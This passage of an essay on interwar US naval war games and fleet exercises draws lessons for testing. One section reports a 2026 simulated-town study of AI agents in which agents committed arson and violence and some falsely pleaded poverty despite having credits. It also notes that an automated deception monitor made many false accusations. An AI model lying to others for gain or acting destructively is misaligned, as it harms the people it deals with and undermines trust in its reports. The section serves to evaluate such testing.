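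The mistake led the college to tell the Navy Department in 1924 that the American fleet was inferior, which fed a dispute with Britain over whether the United States could modify its gun turrets. The college repeated the comparison in 1930 and found the American fleet clearly superior. That result suited Admiral William Pratt, who had helped negotiate the new London treaty and soon became Chief of Naval Operations. Friedman thinks the new answer was right, but some of the data were still wrong because the staff had treated the British gun inconsistently, as Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, a former head of the college's tactics department, found.

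The air rules had similar problems. MacFall rejected the theory that fighters could not stop bombers flying in formation, because if it were true the Navy had "no use" for fighters. A later edition of the rules still had fighters, at odds of two to one, losing 30 percent of their planes to shoot down 20 percent of the bombers. Friedman calls such figures "wildly unrealistic." Under the 1933 rules, heavy anti-aircraft fire brought down 40 percent of attacking dive bombers. By 1939 the fleet was practicing on pilotless drones, which often survived explosions that should have destroyed them, but the college kept its tables through 1941.

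Friedman defends the tables anyway, arguing that even a flawed method made officers compare fleets systematically. That is a good argument for training officers with the tables but a poor one for using them to advise a government on a treaty.

### How much credit the games deserve

Friedman argues that the games made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive, contribution" to victory. By 1941, all but one of the admirals commanding American combat formations had attended the college. Some of them had learned there what aircraft could do, including Raymond Spruance, a cruiser officer who went on to command carriers at Midway. The games also showed that a long campaign would use up aircraft and crews very quickly, and the Navy set up programs to train enough pilots, while Japan did not. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman contrasts Newport with the British naval college, where students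 heard one lecture on naval aviation and played a single game at the end of the course.

The contrast between navies is weaker evidence than it looks. Friedman also notes that the Royal Air Force controlled the Royal Navy's aircraft from 1918 to 1939, which would have held British carriers back however many games officers played. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* reports that Japanese officers also used war games, to study night attacks and formations, but that the games became deterministic between the wars. Newport's games were two-sided, and each team could ruin the other's plan. That may have been what mattered, but the three navies differed in too many ways to tell.

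Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History Winning a Future War* (2019) gives a fuller version of Nimitz's praise, in which he says that "someone or other at the college experienced everything that happened in the Pacific" apart from the kamikaze. Nimitz was not a neutral witness. He had studied at Newport, where his classmate MacFall devised a circular formation that could face attack from any side, and Nimitz persuaded the fleet to adopt it.

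The statement also omits the scenarios that never happened. In two decades of games, players were bound to encounter many different situations. They fought with poison gas and with drifting mines laid mid-battle, and for three years running the Big Game was a war against Britain. None of this happened at sea in the Second World War. Games that cover nearly every possibility are good preparation for surprises, but they are not forecasts, because a commander cannot tell in advance which possibilities will come true.

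No game included a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade, which became the main work of American submarines. No game included kamikaze attacks either. Friedman's explanation is that the Americans had trained so many replacement pilots that they could not imagine a serious navy running out of them.

### The same battle on the floor and at sea

Fleet Problem VII, in 1927, should be ideal for comparing the two methods, because the college played it while the ships were at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's article puts the ships in the Caribbean, but Friedman describes a 1927 exercise that ended in Narragansett Bay, next to the college, with the staff plotting the battle as it happened. These may have been two separate events.

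Either way, such a comparison could check only what the ships really did, such as how far they had steamed by dawn or how long a signal took to arrive. It could not check the damage, because nobody fired live shells in either version. The college also used reports from the fleet's exercises to revise its rules, so the game and the exercise could agree and both be wrong.

In the war games, Orange often attacked at night with torpedoes because this was a sensible gamble for the weaker side. At sea, the Navy did little night training for fear of fatal accidents. The games therefore revealed a danger that the exercises mostly did not. But the game rules did not reproduce the difficulty of controlling ships in the dark. Friedman thinks the Navy wrongly believed it knew how to fight at night, a mistake it discovered off Guadalcanal in 1942.

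### Emergence World

Researchers have been building simulated societies of AI agents for a few years. In Smallville, a Stanford project from 2023, agents lived in a small virtual town for up to a week of simulated time. In 2024, the company Altera AI ran Project Sid, which put large groups of agents into the video game Minecraft for four hours. The agents divided up jobs and spread a religion. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test by the company Emergence AI.

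The researchers built five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in each for 15 days. The agents had over 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, keeping a diary or voting. Some tools worked only in certain places, so an agent had to go to the town hall to propose a law. Laws needed 70 percent of the vote to pass. The town's constitution banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. The towns differed only in the models behind the agents. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture.

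| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favor | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rapid violence and arson | Little | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rising throughout | Moderate | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then leveled off | Most of all, with support near half | 7 |

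The last column counts the times, including repeats by the same agent, that an agent announced it had no credits left and begged for some while the town's ledger showed it had credits to spare. The Claude town had the best record on crime and the worst on this kind of lying, so a test that counted only crimes would have missed the lying. The researchers first had another model search the logs for deception, and it made many mistakes. They could confirm only 12 of its 28 accusations in the mixed town. In some of the other cases, it had accused agents who truthfully reported a theft or a fire.

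Akkil and colleagues put the most emphasis on the mixed town, where agents running on different models lived together. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The researchers conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on its neighbors, so safety tests should use realistic mixtures of models.

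The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence is limited. Three crimes are too few to show a trend. The figure for Grok's own town covers only the four days before everyone died, while the mixed town ran for 15 days and most of its crime came early, so timing may explain part of the difference. The researchers ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they published detailed figures for only one run of each and say the results should not be used to rank models.

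The town also has its own equivalent of the damage tables. Its designers decided how fast agents lose energy and gave them tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings down. GPT-5-mini's agents might have survived if their energy had lasted longer, and no agent could have committed arson without a tool for it. The study varied only the model, so it cannot show how much the outcomes depended on these choices. The town leaves out much of what surrounds a deployed agent, such as customers who give it tasks and an employer who can switch it off. The Newport games, by contrast, modeled a particular enemy in a particular ocean, using the best data the Navy had.

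Researchers can rerun a simulated town with little human labor, changing the rules so that energy lasts twice as long or agents have no arson tool. This is a big advantage over Newport, which could not replay a month-long game with a dozen different damage tables. If Grok's agents still destroyed their town under most versions of the rules, the result would be much more likely to hold outside the simulation.

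## Free-play fleet exercises and the rise of the carrier

A simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. Real ships also run short of fuel, lose their way in fog and attack the wrong target, whether or not anyone has written a rule for it. The Fleet Problems are therefore the best historical case for large, unscripted tests. When the series began, the US Navy had one slow, experimental carrier. By 1940 its officers had argued over most of the questions about carrier warfare that would matter in the Pacific, and had answered several correctly.

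### Langley joins the fleet

Fleet Problem V, in March 1925, set Black, an imaginary country in the area of Hawaii, against Blue, the United States. Black's fleet had to occupy an unfortified anchorage at Guadalupe Island, off Mexico, and operate from there against Blue. Black had the carrier Langley, two seaplane tenders, and the aircraft on its battleships and cruisers. Blue had 15 aircraft on cruisers and two on the battleship Wyoming, which had no catapult and could not launch them.

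According to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*, a 1962 article in *Naval Aviation News*, Langley sent out scout planes every day, never more than ten at a time, on flights of half an hour to two hours. The crew earned a "well done" for launching ten planes in 13 minutes, but none of the scouts found the enemy. On the last morning the planes were due to take off at 5:30 to look over the anchorage, but the chief observer ended the exercise at 5:08.

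The umpires had no carrier battle to rule on, but the commander of the US Fleet still recommended finishing Lexington and Saratoga as quickly as possible and developing sturdier aircraft with a longer range. The evidence for carriers was weak, because Langley's crew had shown only that they could operate aircraft at sea day after day, not that the aircraft could affect a battle.

### Saratoga's raid on the Panama Canal

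Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, was the first to include the two big carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, and involved 72 percent of the Navy's battleships. Admiral William Pratt, commanding Black, had to disable the Panama Canal. Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor defended it for Blue with Lexington, 145 naval aircraft and 37 Army planes. Pratt had Saratoga and a single seaplane representing the air group of Langley, which was under repair. Langley's 24 real aircraft had moved to Saratoga, MacDonald notes, so Black was in effect using them twice.

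Pratt planned to approach from the direction of the Galapagos Islands, with Saratoga, battleships and destroyers together. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the budget did not provide enough fuel for all the destroyers to take such a long route. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the aircraft, suggested taking only Saratoga and one cruiser, Omaha, at high speed, and Pratt agreed. The most influential idea to come out of the Fleet Problems, a carrier striking on its own, thus owed much to a fuel shortage, which McCue calls serendipity. In a scripted exercise, the planners could have assumed there was enough fuel.

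On January 25, Black's battleships caught Lexington at close range, and the umpires spared it, as described earlier, but limited it to 18 knots. Saratoga meanwhile "sank" a Blue destroyer with its 8-inch guns. The blast wrecked one of Saratoga's own planes in the hangar, 68 feet from the muzzle. That evening Saratoga "sank" the cruiser Detroit. Omaha was running low on fuel, so Detroit was ordered to change sides and replace it as Saratoga's escort. Detroit's crew broke the rules by continuing to report Saratoga's movements to Blue.

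Saratoga began launching 70 aircraft before dawn on January 26, about 140 miles from the canal. They reached the locks at about seven o'clock and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the canal out of use. Black lost no planes to enemy action, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender.

Because of a navigational error, Saratoga then met Blue's battleships where its officers expected their own, and the umpires ruled it sunk. A Blue submarine fired four torpedoes from 1,200 yards and "sank" it again. Saratoga stayed in the exercise and launched 13 more aircraft. Lexington's planes arrived while Saratoga's were landing and "sank" it a third time. The next morning, Blue aircraft from a base ashore went looking for Saratoga and bombed Lexington, their own side's carrier. The two ships were nearly identical and only 12 miles apart.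 Saratoga had white stripes on its gun turrets to distinguish it from Lexington, but so many sailors were standing on the turrets that the pilots could not see the stripes. The Navy later painted a large stripe on Saratoga's funnel.

The third sinking is weak evidence. Lexington could attack only because the umpires had spared it the day before and had just lifted its speed limit, and the crew of a "sunk" cruiser had been giving away Saratoga's position. The first two sinkings are more convincing, since a carrier with hardly any escort had run into battleships and a submarine within a few hours. They came after the first strike had taken off, so they did not affect the raid on the locks. But if the umpires had removed Saratoga, more than 70 aircraft would have had nowhere to land, as happened to the Orange aircraft in MacFall's game off Truk.

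Officers disagreed about what the raid meant. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, gave half his report to aviation and worried that commanders kept putting the carriers in danger. Pratt thought hitting the canal was worth losing a carrier. Neither disputed that the strike had worked or that Saratoga had been very exposed. The 1930 maneuvers were the first in which the fleet's organization included a tactical unit built around a carrier.

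### Carriers against carriers

Fleet Problem X followed in the Caribbean in March 1930. Blue had the carriers Saratoga and Langley, and Black had only Lexington. MacDonald's *Last of the Fleet Problems* describes how Blue wasted this advantage. On the first day, Blue's commander judged the water too rough for seaplanes and held back his carrier aircraft as well, because he expected to meet Black's carrier before dark. He canceled flying again on the second day because of the weather. Black's commander sent scouts from Lexington every three hours for 12 hours, and aircraft based in Haiti searched from dawn to dusk.

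Neither side found the other until the fifth day, when Lexington's aircraft spotted Saratoga. Their first attack damaged Saratoga's flight deck. Before the crew could move the planes to the usable end, a second attack finished the ship off. Lexington then sent 15 aircraft against Langley, and later 12 more. These attacks put Langley's flight deck out of action too. Blue fought the main battle without either carrier.

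Lexington's planes also attacked Blue's battleships. Under the rulings, California lost an observation plane, some of its crew and 15 percent of its main gunfire, and West Virginia lost two anti-aircraft guns. Probably no one in 1930 could have known that 15 percent was the right figure. As in the Newport games, the result for the carriers depended much less on exact figures.

The Navy concluded that air power could suddenly reverse a battle. Officers also complained that the scouts had too short a range and could not bomb a carrier's deck when they found one. After Fleet Problem XI, a month later, they recommended permanent groups, each with one large carrier, cruisers and destroyers, that would train together. Saratoga had made its raid with a single cruiser, but after Fleet Problem XII, in 1931, officers added that a carrier needed at least two cruisers and two destroyers and that the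 group's commander should be aboard the carrier.

In Fleet Problem XIII, in March 1932, Blue sailed from Hawaii with nine battleships and one carrier to seize ports on the American west coast. Black defended with one large carrier, some imaginary battleships, and real cruisers and submarines. Black's submarines soon located Blue's fleet, but aircraft then found and "sank" many of the submarines. After several days of probing, the two carriers attacked each other at almost the same time. The umpires ruled both badly damaged, and a Black destroyer later "sank" Blue's carrier with a torpedo.

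Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who commanded Blue's aircraft, noticed that whenever each side had one carrier, each made destroying the other's carrier its main aim. He concluded that the Navy had far too few carriers for a Pacific war and would need six to eight. This was one of the better forecasts to come out of the exercises. In December 1941 the Navy had seven, but only three were in the Pacific, and it lost four the following year.

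The exercises did not settle whether carriers should stay with the battleships. Experienced officers still drew opposite conclusions from Fleet Problem XVIII in 1937, eight years after Saratoga's raid. Black's force commander kept his carriers with the main body and defended that decision. His air commander argued that a carrier tied to a slow formation was certain to be destroyed, because once an enemy carrier came within range, "no security remains" until somebody had destroyed that carrier or its aircraft.

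### Which lessons held in the war

The advice to strike first held up well in 1942. At Midway, American dive bombers hit three Japanese carriers within minutes of each other while the Japanese were still preparing their own attack. McCue finds that the fighting in Fleet Problem X resembled later operations against Japan even in its details.

By 1944 this lesson needed revising. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea, Japanese carriers launched first and lost hundreds of aircraft. American officers had learned to follow incoming planes on radar and send fighters to meet them, a technique called fighter direction. Most of the Fleet Problems took place before American ships carried radar, which helps explain why the attacker usually came out ahead.

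Carriers also proved as fragile as the exercises had suggested. The Navy lost Lexington, Yorktown, Wasp and Hornet in 1942, and a submarine sank Wasp, much as one had "sunk" Saratoga in 1929. But the exercises overstated the danger from surface ships' guns. Battleships caught both Lexington and Saratoga in 1929, and Lexington again in 1933, whereas gunfire from enemy ships sank only one American carrier in the war, the small escort carrier Gambier Bay. Early carrier aircraft had such short ranges that carriers had to come close to their targets. By 1942 carriers could usually stay farther away.

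The Navy still had much to learn about operating several carriers together. After Fleet Problem XIII it adopted a policy of using them in groups of at least two, but it had little chance to practice because it had only two large carriers until 1935, and a two-sided exercise usually needed one for each side. When Blue had both in Fleet Problem XII, they operated in separate groups and failed to stop an invasion. Jones (2026) writes in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that carriers off Guadalcanal in late 1942 still fought alone or in loosely connected pairs, with unreliable fighter direction and conflicting launch schedules. As late as the spring of 1943, the Navy had no definitive guidance on how to organize a formation of several carriers. The fleet could operate them together well in 1944, largely because of its combat experience.

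Pratt and Reeves had shown in 1929 that a carrier could achieve a great deal away from the battleships, but official reports on the exercises focused on operational shortcomings. Jones notes that as late as 1939 Admiral Ernest King was warning against using carriers for sustained strikes. King had himself commanded the carrier Lexington in 1931. Russell writes that the Navy put carriers at the center of its doctrine only after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor had disabled its battleships.

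Jones defends the caution, noting that officers had limited budgets and fragmentary evidence about a future war. That is fair for 1929. Langley's scouts had found nothing in 1925, Saratoga's raid was a single event with generous rulings, and pilots were still flying biplanes of wood and cloth. By 1939 the aircraft were much better and exercises had added ten years of evidence, so the delay is harder to excuse.

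### How the staging limited the results

Fleet Problem IV, held in early 1924, was a rehearsal for an attack on Japanese islands. Puerto Rico stood in for Okinawa, and Panama for an American base in the Philippines. Almost 70 percent of the defending fleet, Black, was "constructive", or simulated. Black's aircraft attacked repeatedly but failed to stop the landing.

It is hard to learn much from that outcome. A paper ship does not misread a signal or stray into fog unless somebody decides it does, and it has no captain who might do something clever. With so many paper ships on one side, the exercise was closer to one of Newport's table-top games than to a contest between two fleets.

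Starting Fleet Problems VI and VII with the two fleets close together limited the crews' practice at searching for the enemy. Fleet Problem VI, for example, lasted only 64 hours and took place in a small area off Panama. When the fleets again had to search for each other in Fleet Problem X, the search took up most of the exercise and decided the result.

Testing in a small search area can make ships seem much easier to find than they would be in war. McCue compares the Fleet Problems with the bombing trials of 1921, in which General William Mitchell's airships searched about 100 miles of coast for the old battleship Iowa. They found it, and Mitchell concluded that ships were very easy to find from the air. Scouts in the Fleet Problems searched more of the ocean and had great difficulty finding ships, and the war showed that their experience was more realistic.

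Artificial conditions do not always spoil a test, though. In the early 1940s, a Navy school taught officers fighter direction in an aircraft hangar. Students playing the aircraft rode tricycles and wore hoods that let them see only a few feet ahead. One foot of floor represented one nautical mile, and the riders pedaled at a matching speed. Trainees on a catwalk played the radar operators and telephoned what they saw to a separate plotting room. The trainees discovered useful exceptions to British practice, for example about holding some fighters in reserve. McCue argues that in some respects the hangar exercise represented an air strike better than the Fleet Problems had. The tricycles kept the right relationship between speed, distance and time, whereas the lone seaplane used in 1929 was a poor stand-in for 24 aircraft.

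### Fuel hoses and landing boats

Some parts of the exercises needed hardly any umpiring because crews performed the task instead of simulating it. Refueling at sea is the clearest case. During Fleet Problem II, in 1924, the oiler Cuyama refueled three ships while steaming beside them, and crews practiced refueling again in Fleet Problems VI and XII. If a hose broke, everybody could see it, and the next crew could try a different method. The skill became essential in the Pacific, where the fleet fought thousands of miles from its main bases.

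The Marines learned to land on defended beaches in a similar way. Many officers considered such landings impossible after the Allied disaster at Gallipoli in 1915. According to McCue, the Marine Corps stopped regular classes at its schools in Quantico, Virginia, and had each officer write out a landing from beginning to end. Senior officers condensed these accounts into a manual, published in 1934. The Navy and Marines then tested it in the Fleet Landing Exercises, held from 1935 to 1941, mostly on islands in the Caribbean.

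The early results were poor. In the first exercise, many boats lost their way in a smoke screen. In 1937, five standard Navy boats foundered in four-foot surf off California. The Marines turned to civilian designs and by 1940 had found a much better boat, built by Andrew Higgins in New Orleans. Higgins boats, later fitted with a bow ramp, carried troops ashore throughout the war.

Repetition worked less well where the exercises could not include real enemy defenses. Gunfire tests in 1935 favored spreading shells over an area instead of aiming at single points. At Tarawa, in November 1943, a short bombardment largely of this kind left many Japanese positions intact, and the Navy moved toward slower, aimed fire. Testers had also found in 1936 that their boats could not cross coral reefs, but by Tarawa the Navy had only partly solved the problem, with tracked vehicles that could climb over the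 coral. The Higgins boats grounded on the reef, and many Marines had to wade hundreds of yards under fire.

### Forecasts or training?

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Felker mainly criticizes the Navy for concentrating on tactics, meaning how to win control of a piece of sea, and so missing what would decide a long war. The argument is strongest for submarines. According to Russell, American submarines sank more than half of the Japanese tonnage lost in the war. A campaign against merchant ships takes months or years to have its full effect, because the enemy has to run short of oil, food and ships. A Fleet Problem lasted a few weeks at most. Its planners could have included convoys and counted the losses, but they could not have observed the effect on an enemy's economy.

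International law, as well as the length of the exercises, contributed to this gap. It required a submarine crew to stop a merchant ship, search it and see to the safety of the people aboard before sinking it, so the Navy planned to use submarines for scouting, laying mines and attacking warships. Russell points out that the Navy still got the right submarines for attacking merchant ships. A submarine that can cross the Pacific to watch an enemy harbor can also sink tankers there. The captains adapted less easily, and the Navy had to replace many of them. StrategyPage's review also lists convoys and anti-submarine warfare as gaps in the fleet's training.

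Despite this criticism, the publisher's summary of Felker's *Testing American Sea Power* calls the exercises valuable practice and credits them with helping the Navy update old strategies. It also suggests that they may have led to ideas that helped the Navy succeed. The book disputes the common view that officers could think only about a decisive battleship battle.

Nofi argues against judging the Fleet Problems mainly as forecasts. StrategyPage lists "Don't confuse exercises with reality" and "Exercise the commanders" among his conclusions. Russell similarly argues that the exercises gave officers and crews the best available experience of what the next war would be like. An admiral who had lost sight of the enemy for four days, or discovered that his own pilots could not recognize his carrier, had learned something useful even if the next war began differently.

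This is a good reply to Felker, but it has limits. Many of the senior officers who ran the exercises had retired or died by 1941, so part of the training went to people who never used it. The U.S. Naval Institute article also says the Navy needed two years of intense combat to get the right people, doctrine and equipment in place. Nofi goes beyond the claim about training and writes, in a passage quoted by StrategyPage, that the Navy "managed to solve virtually all of the problems" of fighting a major war at sea. That is too generous, given the confused carrier operations of 1942 and the submarine captains who had to be replaced.

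### What free play could reveal

The most reliable discoveries in the Fleet Problems concerned how units affected one another. Escorts could run short of fuel keeping up with a carrier. Pilots could mistake a friendly carrier for an enemy one. A commander who kept his scouts on deck could lose two carriers to an opponent with one. Real crews produced these results with real ships, so nobody had to assume them, and their causes were still present in 1942. Most of the results would have been difficult to write into a script.

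The umpires, on the other hand, assumed what damage a bomb would do to a lock gate or a battleship's guns, and they could not learn from the exercise whether they were right. Opinions about weapons kept changing, too. After Fleet Problem XV, in 1934, the fleet's commander called for at least three-quarters of carrier aircraft to carry bombs of 500 or 1,000 pounds, because planes with 100-pound bombs were of little use against an enemy with heavier ones. A ruling could also distort what happened next. Sparing Lexington kept a valuable ship in the exercise for training, but it led to the attack that "sank" Saratoga for the third time.

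The same division probably applies to large tests of AI agents, although this is an inference from naval exercises that nobody has tested. A company might let several hundred purchasing and sales agents trade freely for a week with play money. The testers could learn whether the agents misread each other's messages or all rush to the same supplier, provided that the agents and their tools match those in real use. The testers would still have to choose the cost of a failed delivery themselves. If they restarted every agent that went bankrupt, they would get more data from the week, but they could not see how the other agents respond when a trading partner disappears.

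## Night battles off Guadalcanal compared with prewar night exercises

Night fighting was the clearest gap in the US Navy's exercises. Between August and November 1942, the Americans fought five night battles against the Japanese off Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands. They had radar in all five and more ships than the Japanese in at least three. Yet the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 009* ranks the first and last of these battles among the worst defeats in the Navy's history. American crews had practiced night fighting before the war, but for a very different kind of battle.

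### What each navy practiced

The U.S. Navy expected to beat the Japanese fleet with battleship guns in daylight on the open ocean, and saw night fighting as a way to weaken the enemy beforehand. Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, describes "night search and attack" drills, in which cruisers and destroyers looked for the enemy's battleships the night before the main battle. Cruisers would use gunfire to open a gap in the ring of smaller ships around the battleships. Destroyers would go through it and fire torpedoes at close range, aiming at the flashes of the battleships' guns.

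In the drills, destroyers charged a line of target ships that carried flashing lights to represent gunfire. Severini and Biddle (2026), in *Technology, Behavior, and Effectiveness in Naval Warfare*, note that this simple scenario reduced the risk of collision. It also removed most of the confusion of a real night battle, because the destroyer captains knew where the enemy was and which ships were hostile.

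Accounts differ on how much the Navy practiced at night. Samuel Cox, a Navy historian, writes in *Defeat at Savo Island* (2017) that for most of the interwar years the Navy's approach to night combat was to avoid it. Powers cites another historian who calls night battle practice "an extremely important exercise." But Powers agrees that the drills never simulated small, separate actions like those off Guadalcanal. Hone attributes this to the fleet's manuals, which covered the great battle in detail but left "minor tactics", the handling of small groups, to each group's commander. This worked in peacetime because the same ships stayed together and had time to drill.

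The Japanese had a stronger reason to train at night. As the weaker side under the naval treaties, they hoped to sink some of the American ships in the dark before the main battle. According to Severini and Biddle, they practiced complicated maneuvers at night, even in typhoons, and accepted that this would cause collisions and sinkings. On August 24, 1927, the cruiser Jintsu cut the destroyer Warabi in two during a night exercise. Last Stand on Zombie Island's *Japanese destroyer Warabi, lost in 1927, located* gives the death toll as 119 and adds that another cruiser hit a second destroyer. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese destroyers Fubuki and Uranami* (2018) reports that the two destroyers collided during a practice night attack in March 1935 and that both needed shipyard repairs. According to Young's *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal* (2017), the Japanese navy did not censure officers for such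 accidents unless they had been truly negligent.

The Japanese scenario was also wrong. Neither navy had planned to fight in the Solomons, and Japan's night attacks were supposed to lead up to a great battle too (Spence 2009, *South Pacific Destroyers*). But Japanese crews had practiced steering fast ships close together in darkness and bad weather, and their lookouts had trained constantly with large binoculars. Those skills were useful in any night battle, whereas the American drill depended much more on its scenario.

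### Savo Island

On August 7, 1942, American Marines landed on Guadalcanal and the nearby island of Tulagi. Rear Admiral Victor Crutchley, a British officer, commanded the warships that protected their transports. He had eight cruisers and nine destroyers, one of which was damaged. He split the cruisers into three groups, each with two destroyers, to guard the three entrances to the sound between the islands. Two more destroyers, Blue and Ralph Talbot, patrolled farther out with radar. Crutchley was more worried about submarines than about surface ships, and he issued no battle plan.

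Vice Admiral Gunichi Mikawa left the Japanese base at Rabaul that afternoon with seven cruisers and one destroyer. A submarine and several aircraft sighted him on the way. Some of their reports never reached the force off Guadalcanal, and the rest took more than ten hours on average. One report described two of his ships as "seaplane tenders or patrol boats." On the night of August 8, the Allied commanders thought the Japanese were most likely to attack the next morning. Their crews had been at battle stations for almost 48 hours, so half the men rested that night.

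Shortly before 9 p.m., Crutchley took his flagship, Australia, to a conference. He left Captain Howard Bode of the cruiser Chicago in charge of the southern group but did not tell the northern group. At 12:53 a.m., Mikawa's lookouts saw Blue from 10,900 yards. His ships held their fire and passed in single file. Blue came within 5,000 yards of them but did not see them.

At 1:38 the Japanese fired torpedoes at the southern group, and five minutes later they opened fire with their guns while seaplanes dropped flares. More than 20 shells hit the Australian cruiser Canberra within minutes, before it could fire a shot. The American destroyer Bagley then fired torpedoes that probably hit Canberra too. A Japanese torpedo hit Chicago, and Bode steered away from the battle without warning anyone. The destroyer Patterson did broadcast a warning, but routine messages had been clogging the radio channel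 all night and many ships missed it.

The northern group saw the flashes and took them for a shore bombardment or an attack on a submarine. On the cruiser Astoria, a radar operator reported the approaching ships, but the officer on watch insisted that the echoes came from Savo Island. The Japanese turned on their searchlights and opened fire at 1:50. Astoria's gunnery officer fired back until the captain, who feared that the other ships were American, stopped him. Seaplanes and fuel on the American cruisers caught fire and lit up the ships so brightly that the Japanese could switch off their searchlights.

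Mikawa broke off at 2:16 without attacking the transports because he expected American carriers to attack him at daylight. He did not know that they were leaving. He had sunk four heavy cruisers and lost none of his own ships in the battle, though an American submarine sank one of his cruisers on the way home. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 073* puts the dead at 993 Americans, 84 Australians and 58 Japanese. Severini and Biddle count 1,867 rounds fired by the Japanese and 471 by the Allies. For the 8-inch guns, the largest on either side, the figures were 1,020 and 107.

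### Four more night battles

Rear Admiral Norman Scott, who had been at Savo, commanded four cruisers and five destroyers at the Battle of Cape Esperance on October 11. Young describes Scott's force as haphazardly assembled. But a U.S. Navy account cites the flagship's war diary, which records two weeks of night drills, including firing, searchlight and radar exercises. Scott put all the ships in one line so that each captain could follow the ship ahead.

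The drills did not cover everything. When Scott reversed course, his flagship turned too early, and three destroyers ended up beside the cruisers instead of in front. The cruiser Helena then asked by radio for permission to open fire. Scott answered "Roger," meaning he had received the message. Under the Navy's signal rules, the word could also mean "open fire," and Helena did. Scott ordered a cease-fire a minute later because he did not know where his destroyers were. American shells hit two of them, and one sank. But the Japanese were surprised too, and their admiral at first thought his own side was shooting at him. They lost a cruiser and a destroyer, although the convoy they were supporting landed its troops.

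In November, Scott's ships joined those of Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan, who took command because he was senior by two weeks. Callaghan had no time to drill the combined force. In the early hours of November 13, it ran into a more powerful Japanese force and broke up into single ships fighting at very close range. By Young's account, Callaghan's flagship accidentally fired on Scott's and killed him, and Japanese shells soon killed Callaghan. *Cape Esperance*, an article on Scott's victory, gives the American losses that night as four destroyers and a light cruiser. Still, Callaghan had stopped the Japanese from bombarding the airfield on Guadalcanal.

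Rear Admiral Willis Lee went in two nights later with two battleships and four destroyers. According to Steeljaw Scribe's *The Solomons Campaign*, the destroyers had no commander of their own. The Japanese quickly overwhelmed them. In *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works*, Hone (2017) notes that prewar exercises had shown battleships to be vulnerable at night, and this finding held when electrical failures and enemy shells crippled South Dakota. But Lee understood radar unusually well and used it to bring his other battleship, Washington, into a good position. Its guns sank the Japanese battleship Kirishima.

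The last of these battles was Tassafaronga, on November 30. Rear Admiral Carleton Wright had just taken command of five cruisers and six destroyers, along with a plan written by the admiral he replaced. His radar showed eight Japanese destroyers clearly, but he hesitated before letting his destroyers attack. The Japanese lost one destroyer but replied with torpedoes that sank one cruiser and badly damaged three more.

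Hone thinks Wright hesitated because he did not know his subordinates well enough. Young puts more of the blame on weapons. The bright flash of American gunpowder gave the Japanese something to aim at in the dark, and the 8-inch guns fired too slowly to hit small, fast-turning ships. Prewar gunnery practice, at long range against towed targets, had exposed neither problem. Wright also did not know how far Japanese torpedoes could run. Tassafaronga is therefore weaker evidence about teamwork than Callaghan's battle.

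### Savo Island and Cape Saint George

Severini and Biddle try to measure how much such human factors mattered by comparing Savo Island with the Battle of Cape Saint George, which Captain Arleigh Burke won on November 25, 1943. His five destroyers met five Japanese destroyers returning from a troop landing. Burke's ships detected the Japanese by radar at 1:41 a.m., fired 15 torpedoes from just under 6,000 yards at 1:56 and turned away. The Japanese saw Burke's ships at 2:00, moments before the torpedoes arrived. Burke sank three destroyers and suffered no damage.

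Both battles took place at night in the same theater, between Japanese ships trying to support troops on a disputed island and a mainly American force. In both, the Japanese had better torpedoes but no radar. If equipment decided battles, the Allies should have won more easily at Savo, where their ships outweighed the Japanese by more than 85 percent, than at Cape Saint George, where Burke's advantage was only about 26 percent. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because the results were so extreme. Savo was more one-sided than almost 90 percent of the naval battles in the researchers' data, which go back to the seventeenth century, and Cape Saint George was even more one-sided.

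Behavior differed far more than equipment between the two battles. Crutchley had never commanded American ships. He did not confer with their captains in advance and planned to give orders as the battle developed, as was usual in the Royal Navy. Burke gave his captains written orders and rehearsed them repeatedly. His crews had also practiced combining radar and radio reports in a dedicated room, the combat information center. On the Japanese side, Mikawa's lookouts had seen one ship from 18,000 yards, but those at Cape Saint George, on a similarly dark night, saw nothing until the Americans were within 5,000.

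Severini and Biddle then estimate what would have happened at Savo with the same ships and better decisions. In this version, Crutchley believes an intelligence report that Mikawa is coming, issues orders beforehand, keeps his ships in one line and stays with them. The radar destroyers patrol farther out, and their operators use their sets as well as the technology allows. The Allies then sink all eight Japanese ships in less than 15 minutes. They lose two cruisers instead of four, and a third is damaged. A Japanese force with 50 percent more tonnage would still have won, so equipment mattered too.

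The comparison is more persuasive about the direction of the effect than about its size. Burke's destroyers all had a newer radar with a map-like display, while at Savo only the cruiser San Juan had that model, and it was guarding the eastern entrance, away from the fighting. The Navy had also largely fixed its torpedoes by late 1943, and Burke knew the Japanese were coming. The estimate for Savo corrects many mistakes at once, so it cannot show which one mattered most. It also assumes a skill with radar that most crews lacked in 1942, and Tassafaronga shows that a good radar picture did not guarantee a win.

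### Why radar did not help more

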